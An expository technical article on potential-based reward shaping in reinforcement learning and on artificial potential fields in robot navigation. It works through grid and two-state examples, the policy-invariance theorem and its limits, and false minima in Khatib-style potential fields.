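# Reward shaping that keeps the intended optimum: guarantees, and limits known from robot navigation

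## Rewards, potentials and three kinds of unintended optimum

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to the ones that define the task, usually because those are too rare for the agent to learn much from. The agent may then find a way to collect the extra rewards while neglecting the task. One remedy is to derive the extra rewards from a potential, a number that the designer assigns to each situation.

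Roboticists have used potentials since the 1980s for a different purpose. They let a robot move downhill on the potential and ask whether it can come to rest at a local minimum that is not the goal. Writers in both fields complain of "spurious" or "local" optima, but these terms cover three separate problems, and a proof that rules out one may not rule out the others.

### A robot, a wall and a gap

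The example is a room with five columns and four rows of cells, each labelled (column, row) counting from the bottom left. A wall fills the third column except for a gap at the top, (3, 4). The robot starts at (1, 1), and the goal is at (5, 1), behind the wall.

A state describes the situation fully enough to predict what each action will do. Here it is just the robot's cell. The actions are single steps up, down, left and right, and a step into the wall or the edge of the room leaves the robot where it is. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. The robot receives a reward of 1 for the step onto the goal, which ends the attempt, and 0 for any other step.

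The return adds up the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on of one attempt, but gives later ones less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when an attempt could go on forever, and favours reaching the goal sooner. The examples below use γ = 0.9 unless another value is given. With that value, the shortest route, which takes ten steps, returns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, while a route of twelve steps returns about 0.31. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic and counts only the next reward.

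The optimal value function V* is the highest expected return obtainable from each state. In this room it equals 0.9 raised to the power b − 1, where b is the number of steps on the shortest route to the goal. It rises from 0.39 at the start to 0.66 in the gap and 1 in the cells next to the goal. An agent that knew V* could act optimally without planning ahead, by always taking the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and γV*(s'), where s' is the next state. This action is called the greedy action with respect to V*.

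A learning robot starts without knowing V*, and the reward gives it little information to learn from. Of about a million possible sequences of ten actions, 16 reach the goal, so a robot that moves at random reaches it in ten steps once in 65,536 attempts on average. Longer attempts succeed more often, but every failure returns exactly 0, whether the robot reached the gap or stayed in a corner. This kind of reward is called sparse.

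A shaping term F is extra reward that tells such failures apart. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a potential Φ to each state, higher where the robot seems better placed, and pays

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for a step from s to s'. Two potentials suggest themselves for a room with a wall: minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and minus the number of steps on the shortest route. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared scaled versions of these two on a larger relative of this room, a nine-by-nine grid with one line of wall and a single opening. The table gives both distances for the small room, straight line first and steps second.

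| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 5.00 / 7 | 4.24 / 6 | 3.61 / 5 (gap) | 3.16 / 4 | 3.00 / 3 |
| Row 3 | 4.47 / 8 | 3.61 / 7 | wall | 2.24 / 3 | 2.00 / 2 |
| Row 2 | 4.12 / 9 | 3.16 / 8 | wall | 1.41 / 2 | 1.00 / 1 |
| Row 1 | 4.00 / 10 (start) | 3.00 / 9 | wall | 1.00 / 1 | 0 / 0 (goal) |

### Descending a cost surface

Roboticists usually use a cost φ that is low at the goal, while reinforcement learning uses a potential Φ that is high there. From here on, Φ = −φ, and each distance in the table is a cost φ.

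The surface lies over the free space, the set of positions that the robot can occupy without touching an obstacle. For a robot with a body, a "position" is a full placement, such as (x, y, θ) for a flat robot that can turn. The free space then excludes every placement at which the body and an obstacle overlap, as described in *Obstacle region for a rigid body*, a page of Steven LaValle's online robotics textbook.

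Consider an agent that looks one step ahead and takes whichever action gains the most potential, with no discounting. Its gain is

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = φ(s) − φ(s').

The term φ(s) is the same for every action, so the action with the lowest φ(s') gives the largest gain. LaValle (2020), in *Navigation functions*, calls this greedy descent of the cost a local operator. In a continuous space, the robot can move in any direction. If it takes a short step of length ε along a unit vector u, the gain is −ε∇φ·u, up to terms of order ε², where the gradient ∇φ points in the direction in which φ increases fastest. The gain is largest when u lines up with −∇φ, so the best direction is −∇φ/|∇φ|. As the steps shrink, the greedy agent traces the path of steepest descent, which is also the path of a robot under the standard gradient controller ẋ = −∇φ.

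The word "undiscounted" matters here. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the potential-based term into two parts, which in terms of φ read

F(s, s') = [φ(s) − φ(s')] + (1 − γ)φ(s').

The bracketed part measures progress. The remainder is positive wherever φ is positive, even if the robot has not moved. For any γ above 0, the two parts together rank the actions in the same order as progress alone, but a positive term no longer means that the robot moved to a lower φ. At γ = 0 the term equals φ(s), which is the same for every action, so it gives a myopic agent no direction.

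On the straight-line surface, the greedy robot steps right from the start to (2, 1), where φ = 3. Going up would raise φ to 3.16, going left would raise it to 4, and the wall blocks the way right, so the robot stays there. The cell (2, 1) is a false minimum, a local minimum of φ away from the goal. The far corner (1, 4) is a maximum, since both available moves lower φ. The cell in front of the gap, (2, 4), is a saddle. From there φ decreases in two directions, down along the wall towards the false minimum and right through the gap towards the goal, and it increases to the left. Modern Robotics' *Virtual Potential Fields*, a video lesson, describes a saddle as a minimum in one direction and a maximum in another. Both downhill moves from (2, 4) lead to a φ of 3.61, so how the robot breaks the tie determines whether it heads towards the false minimum or the goal.

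On a smooth surface, minima, maxima and saddles in the interior of the free space are all critical points, where the gradient is zero. The straight-line surface still slopes at (2, 1), so that point is not a critical point, and the robot stops there because of the wall. Designers commonly add a repulsive cost that grows near obstacles, for instance as one over the squared distance. The hollow can survive this change, but it moves off the wall and becomes a true critical point. In the video lesson, three obstacles and a bowl-shaped attraction to the goal leave one false minimum, and one of two simulated robots ends up in it. The repulsion also moves the lowest point of the surface slightly away from the goal.

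Critical points differ greatly in how many starting positions lead to them. Under the gradient controller, φ changes at the rate −|∇φ|², so it never rises, and a robot can end at a maximum only by starting there. Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016), in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*, add that the starting positions that lead to a non-degenerate saddle form a set of zero volume, which is at most a curve in a flat room. A false minimum attracts a robot from a whole region of starting positions. In the small room, six of the eight cells left of the wall lead to (2, 1), and the other two lead to the tie.

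The shortest-route surface has no such trap, because every cell except the goal has a neighbour one step nearer. Descending it is the same as acting greedily with respect to V*, which rises exactly where b falls. LaValle's page on the continuous case, also titled *Navigation functions* (2020), compares a well-designed potential to a ski slope that guides the robot to the goal. The optimal cost-to-go is one such potential, but the designer has to know where the gap is to compute the cost-to-go. Later sections cover navigation functions, which are smooth surfaces whose only minimum is the goal.

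### Three troubles under one name

A false minimum is a feature of the surface defined by φ, so anyone who has φ and a map of the room can look for one without training an agent. The other two problems involve policies. A moved optimum occurs when adding the shaping term makes a policy optimal even though it is not optimal for the task. A local optimum in policy space is a policy that no small change to its parameters can improve, although a better policy exists. The room can be arranged so that each problem occurs without the others.

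An example with only a moved optimum uses the shortest-route potential, which has no false minimum, and gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step nearer to the goal and nothing for a step away. This is the bonus max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)), which Khabibullaev and Dandekar used as a control. A robot next to the goal can finish and collect 2, one for the task and one for the bonus. If it instead steps back and then forward forever, its total discounted reward is 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, so the best policy under the shaped reward never reaches the goal. Murphy gives a similar example from soccer, in which an agent rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it and let go of it repeatedly.

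A better learner does not help here. Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy in small steps that raise its return. Bhandari and Russo (2019) proved in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, such a search cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy. They assume exact gradients, a policy that can assign any probabilities to the actions in each state, and training attempts that start in every state. Under those conditions the robot reliably learns to shuttle back and forth.

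An argument about the returns of all policies can settle whether shaping has moved the optimum. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave one in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showing that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. They also traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to shaping rewards that are not potential-based. In a room this small, one can also compute the best policy with and without the shaping term and compare the two.

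A false minimum appears on its own when the designer uses the straight-line potential in the form F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The greedy robot still stalls at (2, 1), but a robot that maximises its return has no reason to stay there. Pushing against the wall earns 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 at every step, for a discounted total of 3 over an endless attempt, and walking from (2, 1) through the gap to the goal also earns exactly 3 in shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about loops: single steps around a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, yet the discounted total from a given start is the same for every policy. The task reward therefore makes going to the goal the better choice, and under Bhandari and Russo's conditions a gradient learner learns to do so. Proofs about false minima use calculus and topology to count the critical points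 of φ on the free space. The matching experiment is to release a gradient controller from many starting positions and record where it stops.

The remaining case needs a coarser view of the room, with only two states, left of the wall and right of it. Bhandari and Russo give an example with two states that fits. Each period spent on the left costs 1, staying on the right costs nothing, and crossing in either direction costs 2. The robot cannot tell which side it is on, so its policy is a single number θ, the probability of choosing "right" wherever it happens to be. The best choice is θ = 1. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, set γ = 0.8 and start the robot on the left with probability 0.6. Working out the expected discounted cost gives

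J(θ) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

The cost peaks at θ = 0.325. A search that starts to the right of the peak moves to θ = 1, where the cost is 1.2, while one that starts to the left moves to θ = 0 and stays there, at a cost of 5.4.

The reason is that a very small θ produces almost no attempts with two "right" choices in a row. DeWeese and Qu show that the gradient at θ = 0 reflects only attempts with at most one "right" choice. From the left, that single choice means crossing and coming straight back, at a cost of 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, compared with 1.8 for staying put. The gradient therefore omits the benefit of remaining on the right. Their remedy is to evaluate each trial choice over several consecutive steps.

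This example has no shaping term, so nothing has moved the optimum. There is no false minimum either, because a cost φ of 1 on the left and 0 on the right has its only minimum where the robot should be. Adding potential-based shaping built from that φ lowers the whole curve by 0.6 without changing its shape, so the hill remains.

Proofs about this kind of trap concern the return as a function of the policy's parameters. This example does not satisfy the condition of closure under policy improvement. Starting from θ = 0, the best one-step revision is for the robot to stay on whichever side it is on, but it cannot follow that rule because it cannot tell the sides apart. Training repeatedly on one fixed reward from different initial policies would test for this trap.

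In practice these problems often occur together, and a failed training run does not show which one caused the failure. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, trained an agent in a maze with a common policy-gradient algorithm. The reward was 1 if an attempt ended at the goal, and otherwise minus the agent's final distance from the goal. In five runs the agent never reached the goal and consistently settled in a corridor at the top of the maze. One way to diagnose such a failure is to take a policy that does reach the goal and score it with the same shaped reward. If it scores below the learned policy, the optimum has moved. In this maze it would score 1 and the learned policy would score a negative number, so the reward still favoured the goal and the search had got stuck.

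## Proofs that a shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged

An agent that rode a bicycle in circles had shown the need for a guarantee. Ng and colleagues considered an agent that learns from R + F, where R is the task reward and F is a shaping term, while the states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. They proved that if F has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the policies that are optimal for R + F are exactly those that are optimal for R. With this potential-based shaping, comparing the returns of all policies takes only a few lines of algebra. Φ can be any function of the state, even a misleading one, and the designer does not need to know how the environment works.

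### The telescoping sum

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping terms add this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

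If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as the attempt goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀). This amount is the same for every policy because s₀ is the state before the agent's first action. The cancellation holds in each individual attempt, even when transitions are random. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's value in each state s by Φ(s), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The gaps between policies also stay the same, so a policy that falls 0.02 short of the best return still falls 0.02 short after shaping.

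Ng and colleagues reached the same result through Q-values. Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s', a')],

where E averages over the possible next states and the maximum runs over the next action a'. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the average, gives

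Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With γ below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, so these are the optimal Q-values of the shaped problem. Subtracting Φ(s) shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

The algebra predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, Porteus (1975) studied ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that is easier to solve. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of online notes on decision processes, credits Porteus with a result similar to the 1999 theorem.

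### A loop between two states

This example shows what the cancellation prevents. An agent starts in state A, where the potential Φ is 0, and can move to state B, where Φ is 1. From B it can go back to A or move to a goal that gives a reward of 4, ends the attempt and has Φ = 0. With γ = 0.9 and no shaping, going straight to the goal earns a return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while looping between A and B earns 0.

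If the designer adds the same progress bonus as in the room with a wall, max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)), each trip from A to B earns 1. Looping forever returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, while going to the goal returns 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, so the best policy never finishes the task.

With the potential-based term, the step from A to B earns 0.9 and the step back earns −1, which is −0.9 after one step of discounting, so each round trip adds zero. On the way to the goal, the last step earns 4 − 1 = 3, and the discounted total is 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6.

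| Policy, starting from A | Task reward only | With the progress bonus | With γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop between A and B | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Go to the goal | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The first and last columns agree because Φ(A) is 0. For an agent that starts in B, shaping lowers both returns by 1, from 4 to 3 for the goal and from 0 to −1 for the loop.

Penalising retreat is not enough to preserve the best policy. The plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s), without the γ, subtracts 1 for each step back, but this penalty comes one step after the gain and so is discounted to 0.9. The loop then returns a total of 1/(1 + 0.9), about 0.53. Reaching a goal with a reward of 4 is still much better than looping, but reaching one with a reward of 0.4 is worse, since it returns 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.46. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, therefore require the γ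 in the shaping term to equal the one in the agent's own update rule.

### What the converse does and does not rule out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For every shaping term F(s, a, s') that is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which adding F loses the optimum. F may still be harmless in the task at hand. In their summary, they write that transformations other than potential-based shaping may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made", though multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless.

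The argument compares two routes from s to t, each taking two steps, one through u and the other through v. A potential-based term adds a discounted total of γ²Φ(t) − Φ(s) on both. If another shaping term F adds ε more through u than through v, one can construct a task in which every other route carries a large penalty and the task reward is ε/2 higher through v. The best policy for that task goes through v, but adding F makes the best policy go through u instead.

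The progress bonus fails this test if the agent can also wait in A. Going to B and back takes two steps and earns a bonus of 1, while waiting for two steps earns no bonus, although both start and end in A. If the task's own reward is −0.5 for the round trip and 0 for waiting, waiting is better without the bonus, but the bonus raises the round trip's total to 0.5 and makes it the better choice.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, turned this idea into a version of vector calculus for Markov decision processes, the standard models of states, actions, transitions and rewards. In physics, the work done against a conservative force depends only on where a path begins and ends, and such a force is the gradient of a potential. A shaping term is conservative in their sense if it adds up to the same discounted total along every endless path from a given state. The potential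 can then be read straight off. Call the total −Φ(s). Splitting off the first step gives

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'),

which rearranges to F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Their counterpart of curl is the difference in F between two two-step routes with the same ends. If every such difference is zero, and any two steps out of a state can lead to a common state one step later, F is conservative. A world in which the agent can undo every step meets the second condition, because both routes can return to where they began. A designer can therefore test a proposed F on such a map by comparing pairs of short routes.

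The 1999 proof of the converse assumes that any state might lead directly to any other. A designer working with a grid knows that the robot cannot jump across the room, and is unsure only of the position of the walls or the amount of noise. Jenner and colleagues showed that even with this partial knowledge, bounded potential-based shaping remains the only additive term that is safe for every environment on the grid and every task reward. Their proof requires that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the agent could have a separate action for each.

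A designer who fully knows a task can choose a bonus that leaves its best policy unchanged. In the two-state example, shrinking the progress bonus from 1 to 0.8 lowers the value of the loop to 4.21, while going to the goal returns 0.8 + 3.6 = 4.4. Going to the goal is therefore still the best policy, as it is for any bonus below about 0.84. But that limit depends on the goal being worth 4. If the goal is worth only 3, reaching it with the 0.8 bonus returns 3.5, and the loop is again the better choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

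The converse also does not rule out terms that depend on more than one transition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that gives the agent a bonus for, say, exploring, then subtracts it from later rewards before the attempt ends. The deduction is larger than the bonus to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of 1/0.9⁵, or about 1.69, five steps later for the two to cancel in the discounted return. The bonus can take any form, provided that the deductions offset it fully and none depends on a future bonus. The method applies only to attempts that end. A later method from the same group drops that restriction and computes a correction from the learner's own value estimates, but its guarantee assumes that training settles only on stable policies.

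### The optimal value function as potential

The theorem treats all bounded potentials alike, and so gives no reason to prefer one. The Q-values do. If the designer sets Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

E[r + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

This quantity is the advantage of the action. It is zero for an optimal action, and for any other action it is the negative of the return that the agent gives up by taking it. The action with the largest immediate shaped reward is therefore the greedy action with respect to V*, so looking one step ahead is enough to choose an optimal action. The optimal value function of the shaped problem is zero everywhere.

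In the two-state example, V* is 3.6 in A and 4 in B. Moving from A to B gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0, and stepping onto the goal gives 4 − 4 = 0. Going back from B to A gives 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76. In the room with a wall, V* is 0.43 in cell (2, 1), where the robot stalled on the straight-line surface. The shaped reward there is −0.043 for pushing against the wall, −0.082 for stepping left, and 0 for stepping up towards the gap.

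Computing V* exactly would mean solving the task, so in practice Φ is an estimate of V*, and the optimal values of the shaped problem, V* − Φ, are the errors of that estimate. Ng and colleagues estimated V* for a grid in which each step gave a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise went in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 cells of progress per step, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal, counted in cells along the grid, divided by 0.8. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also describes an analysis by Laud and DeJong, who measured the benefit of shaping by the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. With Φ = V*, every action gets an informative reward immediately. When the number of decisions is small, the learning time depends on the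 size of a critical region of states rather than the size of the whole problem.

### Shaping as a choice of initial values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that a fixed potential has a simpler counterpart. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step the learner computes an error,

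δ = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

and adds αδ to Q(s, a), where the learning rate α is a small positive number. Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the shaping term and starts from a table Q₀. The other receives only the task reward and starts from Q₀ + Φ. If both go through the same steps, they make identical updates throughout.

The proof is by induction and assumes that the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far. The shaped learner's error contains γΦ(s') − Φ(s) because the reward includes it. The other learner's error contains the same two terms because its estimate for s' is higher by Φ(s') and its estimate for s is higher by Φ(s). The errors are therefore equal, so the next changes to the tables are equal too.

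In the two-state example, suppose the shaped learner's estimates start at zero and the other learner's start at 0 in A and 1 in B. Both learners then have the same error on each step. On the step from A to B, the error is 0.9, which comes from the shaping reward for the shaped learner and from 0.9 × 1 − 0 for the other. On the step to the goal, the error is 4 − 1 = 3, where the 1 comes from a shaping reward of −1 for the shaped learner and from the initial estimate for B for the other.

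The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the learners behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values. Most common rules do this, including taking the action with the highest value, with or without occasional random moves. The equivalence also gives another explanation of the invariance for Q-learning, which converges to the optimal values from any starting table if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls suitably. The influence of Φ therefore fades. Wiewiora concluded that with a discrete set of states, a designer might as well write Φ into the starting table and leave the reward unchanged.

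The initial values can still affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora pointed out that a learner whose initial values are below the true ones may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In a deterministic environment, a learner that starts above the true values needs only polynomial time. Using minus the straight-line distance to the goal as the potential makes a learner that would otherwise start from zeros start below the true values. In the room with a wall, it sets every initial value at (2, 1) to −3, although the true V* is 0.43. If the learner first tries pushing against the wall, the error is 0.9 × (−3) − (−3) = 0.3, so the value of pushing goes up. A learner that takes the highest-valued action will then push forever unless it sometimes moves at random.

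Adding 6 to the potential of every cell except the goal reverses this. The initial values at (2, 1) become 3, the same push has an error of −0.3, and the learner moves on to actions it has not yet tried. Both potentials have the same best policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in which Müller and Kudenko found that a constant shift of the potential made shaping more effective with neural networks. This change in exploration may be part of the reason, but Wiewiora's proof covers tables and does not carry over to networks without further argument.

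### Unbounded potentials and the ends of attempts

The proof drops the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T), and two of its conditions justify this. One is that Φ is bounded, which always holds when the number of states is finite. In an endless corridor, Φ can be unbounded, and shaping can then change the best policy. Suppose the cells are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, γ = 0.9, Φ(n) = 1/0.9ⁿ, and the robot can either wait or step to the next cell. Waiting in cell 0 earns a task reward of 0.05 per step, a discounted total of 0.5, and nothing else earns a task reward. Shaping adds −0.1 for each step spent waiting in cell 0, a discounted total of −1, which lowers the return to −0.5. Stepping to the next cell has a shaping reward of exactly zero, because the potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks it. Walking forever therefore returns 0 and replaces waiting in cell 0 as the best policy.

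The other condition concerns attempts that end, and it matters far more often. After N steps the leftover is γᴺΦ(s_N), and both N and the final state depend on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first state, which has no reward, whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

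Setting Φ to zero in whatever state ends the attempt solves the problem. The final step then subtracts all the potential that the agent has accumulated, as it did when the step from B to the goal earned 3 instead of 4. This can make the reward for a successful last step negative. With the potential shifted by 6 in the room with a wall, that step has a shaped reward of 1 − 5 = −4, which is correct. Grześ had proposed in earlier work to omit the shaping reward on the last step instead, and here showed that this fails because the sum then ends one step sooner and leaves over the potential of the second-to-last state.

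The problem remains with a single goal when γ is below 1, because the leftover still depends on how long the agent took to reach the goal. If the goal in the two-state example had a potential of −5, reaching it would return 3.6 − 0.81 × 5 = −0.45, so the agent would do better to loop, which returns 0.

The condition also applies to a constant bonus for every step. In a task that never ends, adding a bonus of c per step leaves the best policy unchanged, because the bonus is potential-based with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 corresponds to Φ = −5. But if reaching the goal ends the attempt, the bonuses stop there. Going to the goal then returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.55, less than the 5 from looping forever. Setting the goal's potential to zero while the others stay at −5 raises the final bonus from 0.5 to 5. Going to the goal now returns 8.6, which is the unshaped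 return of 3.6 plus the same 5 that looping returns.

Training runs often stop an attempt after a fixed number of steps, and Grześ's condition also applies then. If time runs out in a state, its potential must be zero at that point, though the state can keep its usual potential when the agent only passes through it. A potential learned from data is not guaranteed to be zero when time runs out, so the designer has to set it to zero.

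### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve the potential as training goes on, for instance by using the agent's latest estimate of V*. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this need not cost the guarantee. Their shaping term is

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t' the time at which it arrived in s'. The value credited on arrival in a state is the same one that the next step charges on departure, so the sum still telescopes, to −Φ(s₀, t₀). Some researchers had believed that an agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had settled. The proof shows that the potential may go on changing forever.

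The time at which each potential is evaluated matters, however. Suppose that the potential of B in the two-state example is 1 at even time steps and 0 at odd ones, and that the designer computes both parts of F from the version in force when the step begins. The agent leaves A at time 0 and earns 0.9 for reaching B. At time 1 it returns to A without penalty, because B's potential has dropped to 0. Looping is then worth 4.74, more than the 4.5 for going to the goal. With Devlin and Kudenko's pairing, the values are again 0 for looping and 3.6 for going to the goal.

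The same mismatch can arise in learners that store past steps and replay them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two cases. If the software updates the arrival term of a stored step but keeps the old departure term, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. If it recomputes both terms from the current potential, each version of the shaped problem has the right best policies, but the problem keeps changing, and the theorem does not cover whether the learner converges.

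When the potential changes on a schedule fixed in advance, it is enough to include time in the state. A potential built from the agent's own value estimates makes the reward depend on the learner's memory, so the process is a standard decision problem only if the state also includes that memory. A guarantee for this enlarged problem does not automatically hold for the original one.

Changing the potential during learning also breaks Wiewiora's equivalence, because a learner's initial values are set before those changes occur. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the values of the shaped learner and the initialized learner then differ by amounts that vary between actions, so the two may explore differently. A single agent still reaches an optimal policy under the usual conditions. With several agents, shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by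 changing only its own policy, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Advice about actions

A potential over states cannot directly express advice such as "turn left here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the method in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a).

The sum now telescopes to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The shaped Q-values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), which can rank the actions differently from Q*. In state B of the two-state example, stepping onto the goal has a Q* of 4 and going back has 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. If the designer tries to discourage going back by giving it a potential of −1, the shaped values become 4 and 4.24, so going back now ranks higher. To correct for this, the agent has to choose the action with the highest Q + Φ, where Q is the shaped value.

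In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tried to accept any form of advice, expressed as an arbitrary extra reward R†. Their method learns a potential Φ(s, a) alongside the Q-values, using −R† as its reward. Once Φ has converged, the shaping term equals R† on average. They derived that the agent should act on Q + Φ₀, where Φ₀ is the initial potential. With Φ₀ = 0 the correction disappears, and they concluded that the agent could take the action with the highest shaped Q-value.

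Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The offset at time t is the current potential Φₜ(s, a), and Φ₀ is correct only for the first state and action the agent encounters. The problem is already visible in the original derivation. If the shaping term comes to equal R† on average, an agent that acts on the shaped values alone maximises R + R†, as if the designer had added the advice directly. The converse does not guarantee that adding R† leaves the best policy unchanged.

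Behboudian and colleagues tested the original method on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an "expert" that rewarded every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs the agent failed to converge to the best policy, and starting with more random exploration did not help. Choosing actions by Q + Φₜ restored the best policy. But when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. When the expert rewards actions, Φ becomes negative. The corrected agent adds the current Φ to Q, and this value can be more negative than the earlier values that shaped its rewards, which discourages the recommended actions.

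Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its Q-values from the task alone, learns Φ separately from the advice, and takes the action with the highest Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice no longer affects the choice of action. In the tests, this agent reached the best policy despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. However, the experimenters tuned the fading time to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the best setting was 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one.

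## Proofs that a potential without false minima exists

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for every bounded potential, including the straight-line one that strands a greedy robot at (2, 1). If the robot only descends the cost and never learns, the designer must choose the potential more carefully. This is usual in robotics, where a controller turns the gradient directly into motor forces.

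### Adding attraction and repulsion

Oussama Khatib and J.-F. Le Maitre introduced artificial potentials in 1978 to steer a robot arm past obstacles. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, described the method as a field of forces in which the goal attracts the robot and the obstacles repel it. A common choice of cost for the attraction is ½D², where D is the distance to the goal. The repulsion from an obstacle at distance ρ is

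½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²

within a range ρ₀ and zero beyond it, where η sets its strength. The controller adds up the gradients of all these terms. The sum is cheap to compute, and Khatib's controller updated its commands 225 times a second while an arm dodged moving obstacles.

A U-shaped wall can create a false minimum. Suppose the U opens to the left, with a back wall from (0, −1) to (0, 1) and two arms extending to the left. The goal is at (3.5, 0), behind the back wall, and η = ρ₀ = 1. A robot that enters the U along its centre line stops at (−0.5, 0), where the goal pulls it to the right with a force of 4 and the back wall pushes it to the left with a force of (1/0.5 − 1)/0.5² = 4. A step forward or back raises the potential. So does a step to either side, because it takes the robot further from the goal and into the range of an arm. The point is therefore a false minimum, and to get out the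 robot would have to move back towards the opening, which raises the potential.

A straight wall also stops the robot at (−0.5, 0), so the trap does not depend on the arms. With a round obstacle, however, the resting point is a saddle. Suppose the robot comes to rest directly behind a disc, at a distance R from the disc's centre and D from the goal. If it drifts sideways by a small amount t, the attraction pulls it back with a force of t, but the repulsion now points slightly outwards and pushes it further off the line with a force of Dt/R. The goal lies beyond the disc's centre, so D is larger than R. The sideways push is therefore stronger than the pull back, and the robot slides around the disc.

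Several round obstacles can still trap a robot if their repulsive ranges overlap. *Autonomous Mobile Robots Controlled by Navigation Functions* (Koditschek, 1989) reported that researchers who kept adding obstacles to the summed potential inevitably ran into false minima. Khatib had acknowledged that local minima could stop a robot in a cluttered environment, and proposed leaving these cases to a higher-level planner.

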